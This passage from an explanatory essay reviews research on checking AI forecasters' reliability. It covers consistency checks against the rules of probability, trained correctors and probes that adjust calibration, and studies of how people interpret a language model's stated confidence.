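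This matters most for distant events, where agreement between forecasters may be the only check available. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes paying $8 for an AI forecast about whether people will catch half as many colds by 2040. The forecast took five minutes and cited 212 sources. Nobody can score it for 14 years, so the author began by comparing it with another forecast. But if both forecasters had read the same articles and made the same assumptions, they could easily agree and both be wrong.

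### Checking forecasts against one another

You can spot some forecasting errors before the outcome is known. If a system gives two opposing candidates a 60% chance each, a trader could sell a bet that pays $1 on each for 60 cents, collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2025) used the size of such guaranteed profits to measure how badly forecasts break the rules of probability. They tested a range of models from 2024 against ten rules. The simplest is that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%, and OpenAI's o1-mini clearly broke it in more than half of the tests.

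Forecasters that broke fewer rules generally had better Brier scores. The best indicator was the rule that the chance of A, multiplied by the chance of B if A happens, should equal the chance of both. On questions from forecasting sites, breaking this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with a forecaster's Brier score. The rule about opposites was a much less reliable indicator, with a correlation of 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions written from news articles. Any such link exists partly because stronger models are better at both logic and forecasting.

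These correlations help in choosing between forecasters, but the investor needs to know which of one forecaster's predictions to trust. An inconsistency proves that at least one of the forecasts is wrong without showing which. A forecaster can also be consistent but uninformative. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question passes several of the checks.

Making forecasts consistent with each other doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Paleka and colleagues made a model's forecasts more consistent on the rules they targeted, but not reliably on other rules, and the forecasts became no more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success with forecasts by GPT-5.1. For each question, they generated related ones, such as whether a candidate would win by at least 1% or at least 5%. They trained a smaller model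 to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts together. The table compares this method with others on 1,587 questions. Negative numbers are improvements.

| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations among competing outcomes | Change in violations among nested outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
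| Nearest consistent set of numbers | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Platt scaling | +1.7% | +28% | +5% |
| Language model without training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were not the most accurate, and one of them made the forecasts worse. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score fell from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of the benefit came from the evidence behind the forecasts rather than the arithmetic that links them.

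### Separately trained reliability predictors

The most successful checks use a second program trained on past questions and outcomes. Dai and colleagues' program is a small language model that takes a question and another model's forecast, then produces a range of plausible probabilities. The middle of the range is the corrected forecast, and the width of the range indicates how uncertain that forecast is. On forecasts by Claude Sonnet 4, the program cut calibration error from 0.104 to 0.027. It also raised AUROC from 0.723 to 0.742, which Platt scaling cannot do.

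Forecasts with wider ranges had worse Brier scores, so the width looks like a useful warning. Some of this comes from the forecasts themselves, though. For the basic distribution the program uses, the variance is

m(1 − m) ÷ (a + b + 1)

where m is the corrected forecast, and a and b determine how concentrated the range is. The top of the fraction is the expected Brier score of an honest forecast. A forecast near 50% will therefore tend to have both a wide range and a poor score, even if the program knows nothing about where the forecaster goes wrong. A fairer test would compare the widths of forecasts with the same probability.

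Other predictors use a model's internal activity. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, such a probe reduced the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044, but its AUROC was 0.756, against 0.758 for the model's stated confidence. The probe improved calibration but was no better at telling right forecasts from wrong ones, so this investor could have got much of the benefit from a good record. On two larger models not trained for forecasting, probes improved AUROC as well, from 0.67 to 0.77 and from 0.69 to 0.78. For one of them, the gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning revealed the answer.

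All these predictors need many examples with known outcomes, and may fail on new subjects. The Eternis probe's calibration error rose to 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera news articles, although the model's own error was higher, at 0.178. Fedorova and colleagues warn that a predictor built for trivia may not work for politics. The predictors have the least to learn from on questions without precedent, which are the ones where people most want an outside check. Probes also require access to a model's internal activity, which companies rarely give their customers.

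### How people read an AI's confidence

A model's uncertainty helps only if the person reading its answer notices it. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) with 301 people and the models GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o. Participants read the models' answers and explanations and estimated how likely each answer was to be right, without seeing the confidence the researchers had calculated from the models' token probabilities.

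People who read the models' ordinary explanations could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was between 0.59 and 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' hidden confidence. On multiple-choice questions, people also greatly overestimated the models' accuracy. Some of this overestimation may reflect the choice of questions, since Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that were hard for the models, and the models got only 50% to 63% right.

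Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them spot errors. Wording also strongly affected trust, which was lowest when an answer began "I am not sure", higher with "I am somewhat sure", and highest with "I am sure". To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's hidden confidence. In those ratings, people were better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

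However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. Most participants lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across these experiments, they kept the model's answer 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. A warning is therefore most useful to someone who can decline to act or consult an expert, as the investor could.

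These were older models answering questions about settled facts. A forecaster that states "70%" leaves less room for misreading, but people may still judge the forecast by the accompanying explanation. In tests of Eternis-Forecaster 8B, researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompt. This moved the forecast by more than five percentage points in 460 cases. In 107 of those, the written reasoning changed no more than it would have by chance, so a reader could not have told from it how much the forecast depended on the missing article.
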